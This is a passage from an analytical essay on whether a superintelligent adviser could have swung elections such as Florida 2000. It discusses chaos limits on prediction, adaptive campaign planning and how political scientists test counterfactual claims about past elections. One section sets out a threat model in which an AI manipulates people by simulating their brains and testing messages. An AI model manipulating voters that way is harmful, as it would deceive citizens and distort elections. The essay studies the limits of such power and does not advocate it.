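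How much of an advantage survives depends largely on how quickly others respond. Fox News had a smaller effect in towns with more cable channels, but competition did not remove the effect entirely. MSNBC did not adopt its liberal strategy until around 2006, ten years after Fox News began. In a campaign, the other side can answer an advertisement the next day, and journalists can investigate a suspicious story within a week. Corrections are least useful in the last few days of a campaign, when a false claim about how to vote can spread before anyone can correct it. Platforms may also respond less than they once did, since Meta and other companies have cut their safety teams. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta did set up special units for the 2026 elections, but Ahmed told CNA that it was too early to say whether the safeguards had worked.

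A superintelligence advising Gore in June 2000 would not have owned a television network. If the experimenter gave it one, any success could be due to the network as well as to its intelligence. Without one, it could still have offered reporters better stories and found out which subjects helped Gore most, but editors would have decided what to print and Bush's campaign would have responded. To raise Gore's chance of winning from 50% to 90%, it would have had to add 1.9 points to his share of the vote. That is four times Martin and Yurukoglu's estimate of Fox News's effect in the same election, and about ten times DellaVigna and Kaplan's. Fox News had also had four years to influence voters, while Gore's adviser would have had five months and no channel of its own.

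## Unpredictable events and the limits of planning

A superintelligence that joined Gore's campaign in June 2000 would have had to choose where to focus its effort without knowing what would happen before November. A more intelligent planner can foresee more, but some events may be impossible to foresee. The clearest argument for such a limit comes from physics.

### Chaos and pinball

In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially, so two almost identical starting points soon lead to very different places. Heninger (2023) shows how quickly this happens in a simplified game of pinball. A ball moves without friction among three round disks, each with a radius of 2 centimetres and separated from the others by gaps of 5 centimetres. The ball travels in straight lines and leaves each disk at the same angle it arrived.

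Suppose two balls approach a disk on parallel paths, a tiny distance d apart. Because the disk is curved, they strike it at points where its surface faces in slightly different directions, by an angle of at least d/R. Bouncing doubles that difference, so the paths separate at an angle of at least 2d/R. By the time the balls have crossed the gap to the next disk, they are at least 2Ld/R apart. Since 2L/R is 5, each bounce multiplies the distance by at least five:

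distance after N bounces ≥ 5ᴺ × d

If d is the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, the two balls are 2.4 centimetres apart after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so one ball could hit the next disk in the centre while the other missed it. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from determining the ball's position more precisely than the width of an atom without making its velocity less certain, so no intelligence could predict the ball's path for more than about 12 bounces.

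Greater precision helps little. A player who can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre can predict its path for only three or four bounces. Placing it a million times more precisely adds only about nine bounces, because each extra bounce requires five times the precision.

Some people are nevertheless very good at pinball. Heninger explains that professionals catch the ball with the flippers and aim for a ramp that scores points and returns the ball to them, which avoids the chaotic part of the table. A commenter on the forum version of the article, *You can't predict a game of pinball*, objected that this defeats the conclusion, because being unable to predict the ball doesn't limit the score. A tweet by the writer Gwern, quoted in the same discussion, claims that professionals can play for days without losing a ball. The article's calculation is correct, but it rules out only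 plans that depend on where the ball will be after a dozen bounces.

### From pinball to voters

Heninger and Johnson argue that chaos prevents any intelligence from calculating the whole future if its knowledge is even slightly approximate. They are replying to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who in 1814 imagined an intelligence that could do this because it knew every force and the position of every object. Weather simulations are useful for a few days, but after about ten days they do worse than the historical average for the same place. The averages often remain predictable. In June, a forecaster can't tell whether it will rain in Orlando on election day, but can look up how often it rains there in early November. In some chaotic systems, however, even the averages change unpredictably.

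The evidence for chaos in people is much less conclusive. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023), also by Heninger and Johnson, reviews experiments in which single neurons behaved chaotically. The retina's response to a flashing light also becomes chaotic above about 15 flashes a second. The brain's electrical activity is clearly chaotic during epileptic seizures, but researchers disagree about whether the normal activity of the whole brain is chaotic or just noisy. The Japanese research institute RIKEN (2024) describes chaos in the cortex as a hypothesis that two of its scientists wanted to investigate.

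It is also unknown whether uncertainty at the scale of atoms ever grows enough to change what a person does. Heninger and Johnson think that some important human behaviour is probably unpredictable in principle. They conclude only that this might make it harder for a superintelligence to manipulate people.

In AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), Heninger and Johnson describe how a superintelligence could try to persuade someone by simulating that person's brain, testing many messages on the simulation and sending the one that worked best. If chaos makes the simulation diverge from the real brain within a second, the method fails. The superintelligence would then have to rely on rules of thumb about how people respond, as human persuaders do, though its rules might be better. Heninger and Johnson think it plausible that the limit on persuasion is fairly low. They suggest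 checking this against the most effective brainwashing humans have achieved, but they had not done so. A commenter on their first essay objected that people are already easy to manipulate, and that those who do it don't simulate anyone's brain.

Much of the unpredictability of individual voters would average out in an election. Suppose that 300,000 of Florida's voters, about 5%, had each chosen between Bush and Gore by tossing a coin. The margin among them would typically have been about √300,000, or 550 votes. That is almost exactly Bush's lead, so random choices by these voters could have decided Florida. But the three-point uncertainty used in earlier examples would be about 180,000 votes there, so this randomness would hardly affect a forecast in most close elections.

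Events that reach every voter at once do not average out. A candidate may fall ill or say something foolish in a debate, and one person's unpredictable behaviour can then affect millions of votes.

### Intelligence over long horizons

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, argue that extra intelligence helps less the further ahead one plans. An advanced weather model easily beats a simple rule at predicting tomorrow's weather, but its advantage shrinks with each additional day until it is no better than the rule. They expect the same in business and politics, where plans run for years and depend on many people who are hard to predict. They therefore think AI would have a much bigger advantage over human engineers than over human chief executives. They also doubt that AI would be exceptionally good at social manipulation, which they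 compare to persuading a dog to give up a bone, where intelligence is little help. They consider these claims more likely true than false, but not proven.

Part of Barak and Edelman's evidence is cognitive test scores from Swedish men's military service assessments. The data come from *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017). This table gives each occupation's average score as Barak and Edelman report it, in standard deviations above the mean for all men tested.

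| Occupation | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.2 |
| Economists | 1.0 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 |
| Chief executives, firms with 250 or more employees | 0.85 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 |
| Mayors | 0.6 |

The chief executives of large firms scored lower than doctors but earned three times as much. Barak and Edelman argue that if fast information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of the population, about three standard deviations above the mean.

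In the second AI Impacts article, Heninger and Johnson offer another explanation for the scores. Leaders may also need charisma, and if voters and company boards accept somewhat less intelligence in exchange for more charisma, the scores would look the same even if extra intelligence always helped. Heninger and Johnson agree that each additional unit of intelligence may help less in a chaotic setting. But finding the best rules of thumb is still difficult, so doing as well as possible may take a great deal of intelligence. They think people with limited AI tools probably couldn't compete with a superintelligence.

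Dal Bó and colleagues draw a more favourable conclusion about politicians from the same records. They find that Sweden's politicians are more able than the population they represent, even after accounting for family background, which suggests that individual competence matters for who enters politics. The scores are weak evidence about a superintelligence either way, because they compare people within a fairly narrow range of ability. Gore's adviser also has only five months, much less than the years Barak and Edelman have in mind.

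### Plans that change with events

A planner who can't foresee events can still choose plans that don't depend on them. One commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay pointed out that people both forecast the weather and find ways to cope with whatever comes. Another wrote that a sensible user would ask a superintelligence for plans that don't require predicting the unpredictable. Registering supporters in every close state would have been such a plan for Gore, because it would have helped whatever happened in October.

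Frequent correction can also replace long-range prediction. The critic of the pinball article gives the example of a fusion reactor, where a fast but not very intelligent control system holds extremely chaotic hot gas in place. AI Impacts accepts that some chaotic systems can be controlled if corrections arrive before the errors grow too large. Controlling the weather, for example, would require new adjustments every day.

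Millner and Heyen (2021), in *Prediction*, studied this trade-off in an economic model and found that short-range forecasts can partly replace long-range ones if people can adjust their decisions over time. A summary by the American Economic Association contrasts such people with a farmer, who chooses a crop at the start of the season and can't change it if the weather is bad. A campaign makes both kinds of decision. Its candidate and platform are hard to change once voters know them, but it can revise its advertisements and travel schedule every day.

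Suppose an election is tied and any of four states is equally likely to decide it. A campaign can improve its margin by two points in one state or by half a point in each of the four. If it must commit a year ahead, it can spread its effort evenly, which raises its chance of winning from 50% to 57%, given the usual three-point uncertainty. If it can wait until the deciding state is clear, it gains two points there and its chance rises to 75%. If late persuasion is only half as effective, its chance is still 63%. The campaign that waits does better even though it knows no more a year ahead than the one that commits early.

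A superintelligence would also be good at preparing for many possibilities. Twenty events that may or may not happen can combine in about a million ways, far too many for human staff to consider. A machine could prepare a response to each important combination and update the responses every night. The campaign would respond faster and more consistently, but preparation can't always repair the damage from an event such as the candidate falling ill.

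A campaign also needs accurate information to correct its course. It learns about the electorate mainly from polls, whose errors can be larger than the margin in a close state. If it reacts to those errors, its adjustments may make things worse. A superintelligence could combine polls with other evidence, but it still would not know exactly where the campaign stood until the votes were counted.

The opponent also corrects course as the campaign goes on. As another commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay noted, an agent that reacts quickly can cancel someone else's influence with much less intelligence. Bush's advisers could have countered the superintelligence's strategy in Florida without understanding it, just by noticing that their lead was shrinking and sending Bush there.

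### Changing the winner and choosing the winner

Unpredictability may make it easy to change who wins an election, even though it makes it hard to choose the winner. An outcome is sensitive if small changes could have made it different, in any direction. Steering means using what can be known beforehand to make a chosen outcome more likely.

Imagine that somebody delays a candidate's plane by ten minutes, a year before the vote. Like the rearranged diary described earlier, the delay alters which accidents happen later. If the differences keep growing, it in effect redraws the election from the same range of possible results. Then

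chance of a different winner = 1 − p

where p is the actual winner's win probability at the time of the delay. If the winner had a 75% chance, there is a 25% chance that the other candidate wins the redrawn election. If the winner was an outsider with a 25% chance, there is a 75% chance of a different winner, so upsets are the easiest results to change. None of this takes any skill, and a mechanical fault in the plane would do just as well as a superintelligence.

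The delay does not help a chosen candidate, so an outsider with a 25% chance of winning before it still has a 25% chance after it. To improve those odds, somebody would have to know which small disturbance leads to victory. If a planner could foresee the results of five independent redraws and pick one, the outsider's chance would rise to 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76%. But nobody, however intelligent, can foresee those results in a chaotic system, and the real election is held only once. A superintelligence could therefore have great power to change the course of history but very little power to choose the new course.

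The formula also assumes that the disturbance redraws everything uncertain, which is probably too strong. Some uncertainty in June comes from not knowing what voters already think, and a late plane doesn't change what they think. With the earlier figures of four points for errors in the estimated margin and three for later events, a disturbance that redraws only the later events has about a 28% chance of changing the winner of an even race, rather than 50%. Many disturbances may also die out, for example if the pilot makes up the ten minutes before landing. AI Impacts notes that historians still debate whether a single person can have a lasting effect on history.

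### How far ahead anyone can forecast

If small disturbances usually grew, presidential elections would be very hard to forecast months ahead. In a 1993 article on why campaign polls are so variable when votes are so predictable, Andrew Gelman and Gary King argued that the state of the economy and a few other facts allow a fairly good forecast of the final vote before most of the campaigning happens, even though polls swing widely during the campaign. On this account, voters learn during the campaign and gradually settle on the candidate whom their party loyalties and interests already favoured. The effect of a bad week in June therefore shrinks over time and is small by November, whereas in a chaotic system it would grow.

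A good forecast of the vote, typically wrong by a few points, will predict the winner of a landslide but not of a close race. The best-known academic models in 2000 predicted a clear victory for Gore, but he led the national vote by only half a point. Very small changes may decide the winner even when the vote share is fairly stable.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts' accuracy on political questions fell towards chance when they forecast about five years ahead. Barak and Edelman quote his advice to ignore "clocklike" questions, which simple rules can answer, and "cloud-like" ones, which nobody can answer, and to concentrate on those in between, "where effort pays off the most". Reagan's re-election was close to a clocklike question by the autumn of 1984, while the exact result in Florida was still a cloud-like one in June 2000. A superintelligence would probably have gained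 most from the questions in between, such as which few states would be close in November.

AI forecasters have been catching up with skilled humans. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) cites results that the forecasting platform Metaculus published in May 2025 under the title "Pro Forecasters Crush Bots". *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) also describes language models as well behind expert humans, but it relies on a 2024 benchmark for this. The more recent Astral Codex Ten article mentioned earlier only predicted that AI would match the best humans.

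Forecasting during a campaign also requires revising forecasts properly when news arrives. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* summarises research in which models revised their forecasts too cautiously and inconsistently. A campaign that relied on such a model for daily decisions would react too slowly to real changes.

The 2000 election can't fairly test a current model's foresight because the model's training data includes Bush's win. Other research cited in the same work found that telling models to answer as if an outcome were unknown doesn't reliably reproduce real ignorance. A model's answer in 2026 that it would have sent Gore to Florida may therefore be based on the known result.

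### The shocks of 2024

On 13 July 2024, a gunman shot at Donald Trump at a rally in Butler, Pennsylvania, wounding him in the ear. Eight days later, Joe Biden withdrew from the race and endorsed Kamala Harris. A plan that either side had fixed in 2023 would have included neither event.

Campaigns could foresee that somebody might attack a candidate, which is why candidates have bodyguards. But no forecast a year ahead could have given the day, the place or the bullet's path. A few centimetres separated a minor wound from the death of a presidential candidate. Events at that moment were extremely sensitive to small changes, but there was almost no opportunity to steer them, because nobody could have based a plan on such a small difference.

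Trump responded within seconds by raising his fist to the crowd, and photographs of the gesture became some of the best-known images of the campaign. A superintelligence could have helped him use the photographs afterwards, but it would have had no time to advise him on the stage. Biden's campaign could do little in response, and it moved to suspend its television advertisements.

Biden's withdrawal was much easier to foresee. He was 81, many voters had told pollsters for years that he was too old, and the 27 June debate that led to his withdrawal had been scheduled weeks beforehand. A good forecaster could have given a substantial probability to his leaving the race, even without knowing the date. The most valuable advice to the Democrats might have come in 2023, when there was still time to hold a competitive primary, but a superintelligence would still have had to persuade Biden to act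 on it.

Both parties also had time to exploit the withdrawal. Harris had enough support from delegates to secure the nomination within about two days, and inherited a campaign organisation that was already running. The Republicans had campaigned against Biden for months and finished their convention only three days before he withdrew, so they had to redirect their campaign at Harris. An adviser who had prepared for Harris in the spring would have saved them time. Trump still won in November, but we can't tell from that whether he would also have beaten Biden.

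Five days before the 2000 election, a television station in Maine reported that police had arrested Bush for drunk driving in 1976. The news surprised most voters, but Bush already knew about the arrest. Unlike the path of a gunman's bullet, it was something he could have told an adviser about in advance, and the adviser could have persuaded him to disclose it in 1999.

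## How claims about past elections are tested

Karl Rove, Bush's chief strategist in 2000, later wrote that news of the drunk-driving arrest may have lowered Bush's share of the vote by two percentage points, causing him to narrowly lose four states. Nobody can rerun the election without that news, but political scientists have developed standards for judging such claims, and some claims about past elections meet them much better than others.

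### Standards for historical counterfactuals

Fearon (1991) argues in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science* that a researcher who can't run an experiment has only two ways to check whether one event caused another. One is to compare real cases with and without the supposed cause and see whether the effect tends to accompany the cause. The other is to imagine the same case without the cause and argue about what would have followed. A single election can't support a causal conclusion on its own, because the degrees of freedom in a comparison are the number of cases minus the number of explanatory variables minus one. For one election and one proposed cause, that is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. The researcher therefore has to add cases, either real or imagined.

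An imagined case rests on general principles and historical facts. Fearon gives the example of Stephen Van Evera's theory that European leaders' faith in attacking first was a major cause of the First World War. Van Evera imagined the leaders of 1914 believing that defenders had the advantage, assumed they would have acted rationally on that belief, and concluded that the crisis would probably have stayed local. Scott Sagan replied that states with purely defensive armies might have been unable to make credible threats on behalf of their allies, which could have led to war in another way.

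Sagan's objection concerns what the philosopher Nelson Goodman called cotenability. An imagined change is cotenable with the rest of the story if the facts the argument relies on could still have been true after the change. Fearon thinks the test is whether the other causes of the outcome would stay the same, even if the change itself could never really have happened. He expects small causes, such as a single decision, to pass this test more easily than large ones, such as nationalism, because changing them requires fewer other changes.

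Tetlock and Belkin (1996), in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*, included cotenability in a list of six criteria:

- Clarity: the claim specifies what changes and what would have followed.
- Cotenability: the principles linking the change to the result are consistent with the change and with each other.
- Minimal rewriting: the change alters as few well-established historical facts as possible.
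- Theory: the linking principles agree with well-established theories.
- Statistics: they also agree with well-established statistical patterns.
- Projectability: they have implications that researchers can test on other real cases.

The rule about minimal rewriting excludes scenarios such as Napoleon with missiles. Virmajoki (2020), in *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals*, argues that the rule shouldn't apply everywhere. A culture of 1,000 bacteria that doubles every hour can't contain 8,000 after two hours, but we can still say that if it did, it would contain 16,000 an hour later. An impossible change can therefore still show what depends on what. Virmajoki accepts the rule as practical advice, because a far-fetched change may leave us with no real cases for comparison.

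*The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals* (King and Zeng, 2006) expresses that practical worry mathematically. A researcher can use American data to estimate fairly well how far a president's approval would fall if inflation rose by 2 percentage points. The same model also produces an estimate for a rise of 200 points, but that estimate comes almost entirely from the model's assumptions.

To see why, take two models, g₁ and g₂, that fit the data about equally well and therefore agree near its centre, X*. Suppose that the slope of the first never exceeds L₁ and the slope of the second never exceeds L₂. Between X* and some other point x, the first model's prediction can change by at most L₁|x − X*| and the second's by at most L₂|x − X*|. So at x they can disagree by up to

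|g₁(x) − g₂(x)| ≤ (L₁ + L₂) × |x − X*|

If each model allows approval to change by at most 2 points for each point of inflation, their predictions can differ by up to 8 points after a 2-point rise in inflation. After a 200-point rise the limit is 800 points, which rules out nothing because approval is measured from 0 to 100. The models may still agree, but we can't tell from the data whether they should. The usual confidence intervals don't reveal the problem, because they assume that the chosen model is correct. Looking for a better model won't help without better data, a better theory or a different question.

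This standard can be too strict. In *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals*, a 2009 reply to critics, King and Zeng accepted that their measures may be too conservative if a researcher's further assumptions are true, though researchers are usually unsure whether they are. A well-supported theory can justify an answer far outside the data, as when physicists predict an eclipse a century ahead, but political science has few theories that are so well supported.

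### The butterfly ballot

In November 2000, voters in Palm Beach County, Florida, used a ballot that listed presidential candidates in two columns with a single line of punch holes between them. Bush and Gore were the top two names on the left, but the second hole was for Pat Buchanan of the Reform Party, the top name on the right. A Gore supporter who looked only at the left column might therefore punch Buchanan's hole, while a Bush supporter would still punch the correct one.

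In *The Butterfly Did It* (2001), Wand, Shotts and colleagues estimated that at least 2,000 Democrats voted for Buchanan by mistake, more than Bush's margin of 537 votes. They first checked whether Buchanan's 3,407 votes in the initial count were unusual. For each state, they used the previous presidential election and county populations to predict his vote in every county, then compared the predictions with the results.

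Chance shifts a candidate's vote share more in a small county than in a large one, so tests for anomalies need to adjust for county size. Suppose Buchanan is expected to get 1% of the vote in two counties, one with 100 voters and one with 100,000, but gets 3% in both. In the small county, he has two more votes than expected, which is about two standard deviations and could easily be chance. In the large county, he has 2,000 more, or about 64 standard deviations. After adjusting for size, Wand and colleagues found that Palm Beach had the most anomalous excess of Buchanan votes among 3,053 counties.

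An unusual result doesn't prove that the ballot caused it. Rove said at the time that Buchanan had strong support in the county, which startled Buchanan's sister, who managed his campaign. *The Buchanan Vote in Florida, November 18, 2000* (2000) raised a more careful doubt. A Reform candidate for Congress had received 2,651 votes in Palm Beach, which the butterfly layout couldn't explain, so the county may have had more Reform voters than expected.

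Further comparisons make it unlikely that Buchanan's unusually high vote in Palm Beach County reflected real support. His votes came mostly from precincts that supported Democrats for other offices, not from those that supported other Reform candidates. Absentee voters in the county used a ballot without the butterfly layout, and Buchanan's share among them was a quarter of his share on election day. His absentee and election-day shares did not differ significantly in any other Florida county. Individual ballots showed that people who voted for the Democratic Senate candidate chose Buchanan more often on election day than by absentee ballot.

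The absentee ballots come close to supplying the missing counterfactual, because they show how people in the same county voted in the same election with an ordinary layout. Absentee voters may differ from other voters, but the rest of Florida provides a check on that. Each vote moved from Buchanan to Gore changes the margin by one, so Gore needed 538 of the 2,000, or 27%. He would therefore have won even if most of these voters had made some other mistake or left the line blank.

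Wand and colleagues served as unpaid expert witnesses in a lawsuit over the ballot, so they weren't complete outsiders. But their main comparisons use public records. The claim also meets all six of Tetlock and Belkin's criteria. It changes only the layout of one ballot, a change that hardly anyone outside the county would have noticed before the vote.

### The Comey letter

On 28 October 2016, eleven days before the presidential election, the FBI director James Comey told Congress that the bureau had found emails that might be relevant to its investigation of Hillary Clinton's private server. In *The Comey Letter Probably Cost Clinton The Election* (2017), the election forecaster Nate Silver argued that she would probably have become president without the letter. *The Evidence That the Comey Letter Threw the Election Is Overwhelming*, published by Lawyers, Guns & Money, reports that Silver's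 site projected her 5.9 points ahead just before the news and 2.9 points ahead a week later. In the average swing state her lead fell from 4.5 points to 1.7. Silver thought the letter might have moved the margin by anywhere from one point to three or four. Even one point would have been enough to change the outcome, because she lost each of the three deciding states by less than that.

The claim that James Comey's letter changed the outcome of the 2016 election has a plausible mechanism, since the story dominated the news, and it involves imagining only one different decision, Comey's. But the letter reached the whole country at once, so researchers have no group of voters who missed it. They can only compare polls from before and after the letter.

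Clinton's decline may also have begun before the letter appeared. Fortune (2016) observed four days before the vote that Trump had already been gaining when the letter appeared. In its review of that year's polls, the American Association for Public Opinion Research dated the start of Clinton's decline to 24 or 25 October, and called the evidence for a meaningful effect on the result mixed at best. The reviewers allowed that she might have lost about two points at first because of the letter, but her support seemed to recover slightly in the last few days. Other news could explain an earlier start, such as the government's announcement on 24 October of steep rises in health insurance premiums.

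The neuroscientist and poll analyst Sam Wang considered the effect of Comey's letter settled. In 2017 he added a note to *The Comey effect* (Wang, 2016) saying that smoothing methods are poor at detecting sudden changes. An average that includes polls from several days on either side of an event will make a sharp drop look like a gradual slide that began earlier. This is a good reason not to rely too heavily on a trend line, but it doesn't prove that the drop began with the letter, since a real gradual slide would look much the same.

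Polls can also exaggerate shifts in voters' preferences. After bad news, a candidate's supporters may become less willing to answer surveys, so her lead in the polls falls even if nobody has changed their mind. Gelman, Goel and colleagues found in *The Mythical Swing Voter* (2016) that most of the apparent swings in the 2012 campaign came from changes in who responded.

If the letter's lasting effect on the margin was equal in all three states, it was decisive if that effect exceeded 0.76 points, Trump's largest lead in any of them. If our best estimate of the effect is one point, with a standard deviation of one point, the chance that the letter was decisive is Φ(0.24), or about 60%. With the same standard deviation, the chance is 89% if the best estimate is two points and 40% if it is half a point. Silver's "probably" is therefore defensible, but the probability depends on an effect that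 polls can't measure to within a point. Washington Monthly (2017) found Silver convincing and noted that he didn't try to weigh other factors, most of which are impossible to measure. He would have needed to weigh them to call the letter the main cause, but not to argue that it was decisive.

### Russian accounts and Cambridge Analytica

Claims that online manipulation elected Trump have less support. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) matched the Twitter feeds of nearly 1,500 Americans with surveys taken before and after the 2016 vote to see who might have encountered posts from Russia's foreign influence accounts. One per cent of users accounted for 70% of the exposure. The people most exposed were strong Republicans, who were already likely to vote for Trump. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's feed contained about four posts a day from the Russian accounts,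 compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from American politicians. Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting.

As with the field experiments on campaigns, finding no relationship doesn't rule out an effect large enough to matter. If half of the 1,500 people saw the posts, the standard error on the difference in vote shares would be about 2.6 points before adjusting for the earlier interviews, and Clinton needed only 0.28% of voters in the three states to switch. The pattern of exposure is better evidence against the claim, because posts that mostly reach committed supporters can change few votes. The research covers only Twitter, so it doesn't test the effect of the Democratic emails that Russian hackers stole, which reached voters through ordinary news coverage.

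Cambridge Analytica, a British consultancy that worked for Trump's campaign, became famous in 2018 for using data taken from millions of Facebook accounts without the users' consent. It supposedly used psychological profiles to predict which message would work on which voter. The UK Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, examined the company's equipment and records and reported to Parliament in October 2020. She found that it had mostly used well-known methods and commonly available technology. The company claimed in its marketing to have more than 5,000 pieces of data on each of 230 million Americans, which she thought might have been an exaggeration, and some of its own staff had doubted its predictions were reliable. She found no evidence that it had worked on the Brexit referendum beyond some early enquiries.

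Denham was investigating breaches of data protection law and didn't measure votes. But anyone who claims that a company changed an election needs some reason to think its methods worked, and in this case most of the reasons came from the company's sales material. The AI experiments described earlier, in which personal information made messages only slightly more persuasive, also count against the claim. In much of the public argument, people treated proof that data had been used illegally as proof that it had been used effectively, but these are separate questions.

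### Romania's annulled election

Romania is a rare case of a court cancelling a national vote because of how a campaign had influenced voters. On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a nationalist who had been in single figures in most polls a few weeks earlier, came first in the opening round of the presidential election with 23%. He reported spending nothing on his campaign. On 2 December the Constitutional Court confirmed the result after a recount. Two days later the president released intelligence documents on the campaign, and on 6 December the court annulled the whole election, while Romanians abroad were already voting in the second round.

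The documents described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that had become very active in the two weeks before the vote, and one user who had paid about $381,000 to people promoting Georgescu. They also reported more than 85,000 attempted cyberattacks on election systems. The intelligence services thought the operation resembled the work of a foreign state, but published little evidence connecting it to Russia. The court held that undeclared money and the hidden use of digital technology had distorted voters' choices and given one candidate an unfair advantage. It didn't find that anyone had falsified the count, and it didn't estimate how many votes the campaign had changed.

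A court can find an election unfair without estimating how many votes were changed, but the claim that TikTok put Georgescu in first place requires that estimate. He finished about 350,000 votes ahead of the candidate in third place, so the hidden promotion got him into the second round only if it brought him a net gain of at least that many votes. His support rose very fast, but the polls don't show how much of the rise came from the paid accounts, from his own videos, which many people watched willingly, or from anger at the governing parties.

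The Venice Commission, which advises European states on constitutional law, warned in January 2025 that courts should not annul elections based on classified intelligence alone, and that the effect of online campaigning on voters is hard to prove. The investigative site Snoop had already reported that tax officials traced one of the TikTok campaigns to money from the National Liberal Party, which had its own candidate. The party denied meaning to promote Georgescu. In September 2025 prosecutors charged Georgescu, who denies wrongdoing, over an alleged plan to overturn the constitutional order and described a wider Russian influence operation.

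The authorities barred Georgescu from the repeat election in May 2025. George Simion, a nationalist who had won 14% in November 2024 and now promised to bring Georgescu to power, took 41% in the first round and lost the second to Nicușor Dan. This result suggests that many Romanians wanted a candidate like Georgescu, with or without the TikTok accounts. But the annulment had angered voters, so the repeat election doesn't show what would have happened in a clean election that November.

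### Brexit and its branches

Dominic Cummings, who directed the official campaign to leave the European Union, wrote one of the most detailed insider accounts of why it won. In a January 2017 essay about the "branching histories" of the referendum, he objected to explaining the result by one big reason. He argued that about 600,000 people deciding differently would have reversed the result, and that many small events could therefore have changed it. He also thought the campaign would have lost without immigration as an issue, and would probably have lost without its claim that Britain sent the EU £350 million a week and could spend that money on the health service instead.

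The general point about branches is sound and agrees with the arithmetic of the margin. His specific claims are harder to assess. Every part of the country heard about the £350 million, so there is no comparison group, and he cites the campaign's own research, which outsiders can't check. He also had an obvious interest in believing his decisions mattered, although he gives much credit to luck and the other side's mistakes.

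In a later essay, *On the referendum #31*, Cummings puts the cost of changing the course of history in 2016 at roughly £1 million. To be decisive, that spending must have switched at least 634,751 votes to Leave, since otherwise Leave would have won anyway. That is about £1.60 per voter, far below the $48 to $100 that Chen and colleagues estimated it costs to persuade one person about college fees. The campaign may have been unusually efficient, or immigration and the financial crisis may already have moved the votes credited to the spending.

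Cummings argues that such bargains survive in politics because, unlike in the stock market, nothing corrects an error once someone exploits it. This argument contradicts the idea of an efficient market for power and, if correct, would favour a superintelligence. One successful campaign can't establish it, because testing it also requires evidence from campaigns that tried something equally unconventional and lost.

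### Many decisive causes at once

Florida in 2000 shows why so many people can claim that their favourite cause decided an election. The butterfly ballot is only one possible cause. Burden (2001) explained that the race was so close that Buchanan and Ralph Nader, the Green candidate, could affect the result when more popular minor candidates had not. Nader received 97,488 votes in Florida. Herron and Lewis (2007) used individual ballots to estimate that about 60% of his voters would have preferred Gore and 40% Bush. If all of them had voted for whichever of the two they preferred, Gore would have gained about 19,500 votes on Bush.

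| Cause | Estimated cost to Gore's margin | Cost as a multiple of 537 |
|---|---|---|
| Butterfly ballot | at least 2,000 votes | 4 |
| Fox News (low estimate) | about 18,000 votes | 34 |
| Nader's candidacy | about 19,500 votes | 36 |

If any one of these causes had been absent and the others had stayed in place, Gore would probably have won, so each was decisive. If "responsibility" means the probability that a cause was necessary, each has a share close to 100% and the three together have nearly 300%. The total can exceed 100% because each share refers to a different imagined election, with a different cause removed. Similarly, when a court splits five to four, each judge in the majority is fully decisive because any one of them could have reversed the decision by switching sides. When it splits six to three, no single judge could have reversed it, so none is decisive.

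The same arithmetic can hide a real effect. If two causes had each reduced Gore's total by 300 votes, removing either one would have left Bush ahead by 237, so neither would have been decisive alone, but removing both would have made Gore president. A cause's size therefore describes its importance better than whether it was decisive, since size doesn't depend on what other causes were present. Even size has limits when causes interact. Some voters confused by the ballot might have chosen Nader, for example, so the rows of the table can't simply be added.

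Fearon discusses a related difficulty, which historians call Cleopatra's nose. If her nose had been shorter, Antony might not have loved her, and much of later history, perhaps including the First World War, might have been different. But nobody thinks her nose caused the war. Fearon suggests that a cause should also have made the outcome noticeably more likely than the many other things that could have happened. The butterfly ballot passes this test, because anyone who studied the layout beforehand could have predicted that it would lose Gore votes. A rally that started ten minutes late may also have been necessary for Bush's win, but it gave nobody a reason to expect him to win.

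### Hindsight and expert judgement

Knowing what happened makes it hard, even for a careful person, to judge what might have happened. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a short account of a little-known war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked them to estimate the probability of four possible endings. One group didn't know the result. Each of the other groups read that a particular ending had occurred, which for most of them was false. People who didn't know the result gave a British victory a probability of about 34% on average, while those who had read that it happened gave it 57%. People who had read a false ending also gave that ending a higher probability. In another experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have if they hadn't known the outcome, and they still rated the reported outcome as more likely.

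Hindsight can bias judgments about whether the 2000 result could have been changed, in two directions. Knowing that Bush won makes his victory look more secure than it was in June, so people may underestimate Gore's chance of winning without help. But knowing that Florida decided the election makes the right plan for changing the result look obvious. Using only estimates recorded before the vote, such as the forecasts that Gore would win comfortably, partly corrects for hindsight.

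Experts have this problem too. Tetlock, the co-editor of the six criteria, asked specialists about histories that nearly happened and found that they tended to accept those that suited their theories. Conservative specialists on the Soviet Union mostly rejected the idea that removing Stalin early would have produced a much milder regime, while liberal specialists were more open to it. Liberals were also readier to agree that the Cold War would have ended in the same way without Reagan's hard line. In another study, Tetlock presented specialists with made-up discoveries from Soviet archives and varied which side the discoveries supported. The specialists found more faults in the research when they disliked its conclusion.

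In *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock*, Tetlock recalls that neither conservatives nor liberals had predicted how radical Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms would be, yet almost everyone later felt they had been right in some way. Conservatives said that American pressure had forced the Soviet Union to change, while liberals said that its failing economy would have forced the change anyway. Politicians have even stronger motives to interpret the past in their own favor. Levy, a political scientist, observes that leaders defend their policies by describing the disasters that any alternative would have caused. A losing campaign also finds it more comfortable to blame a foreign power or an FBI director than its own candidate.

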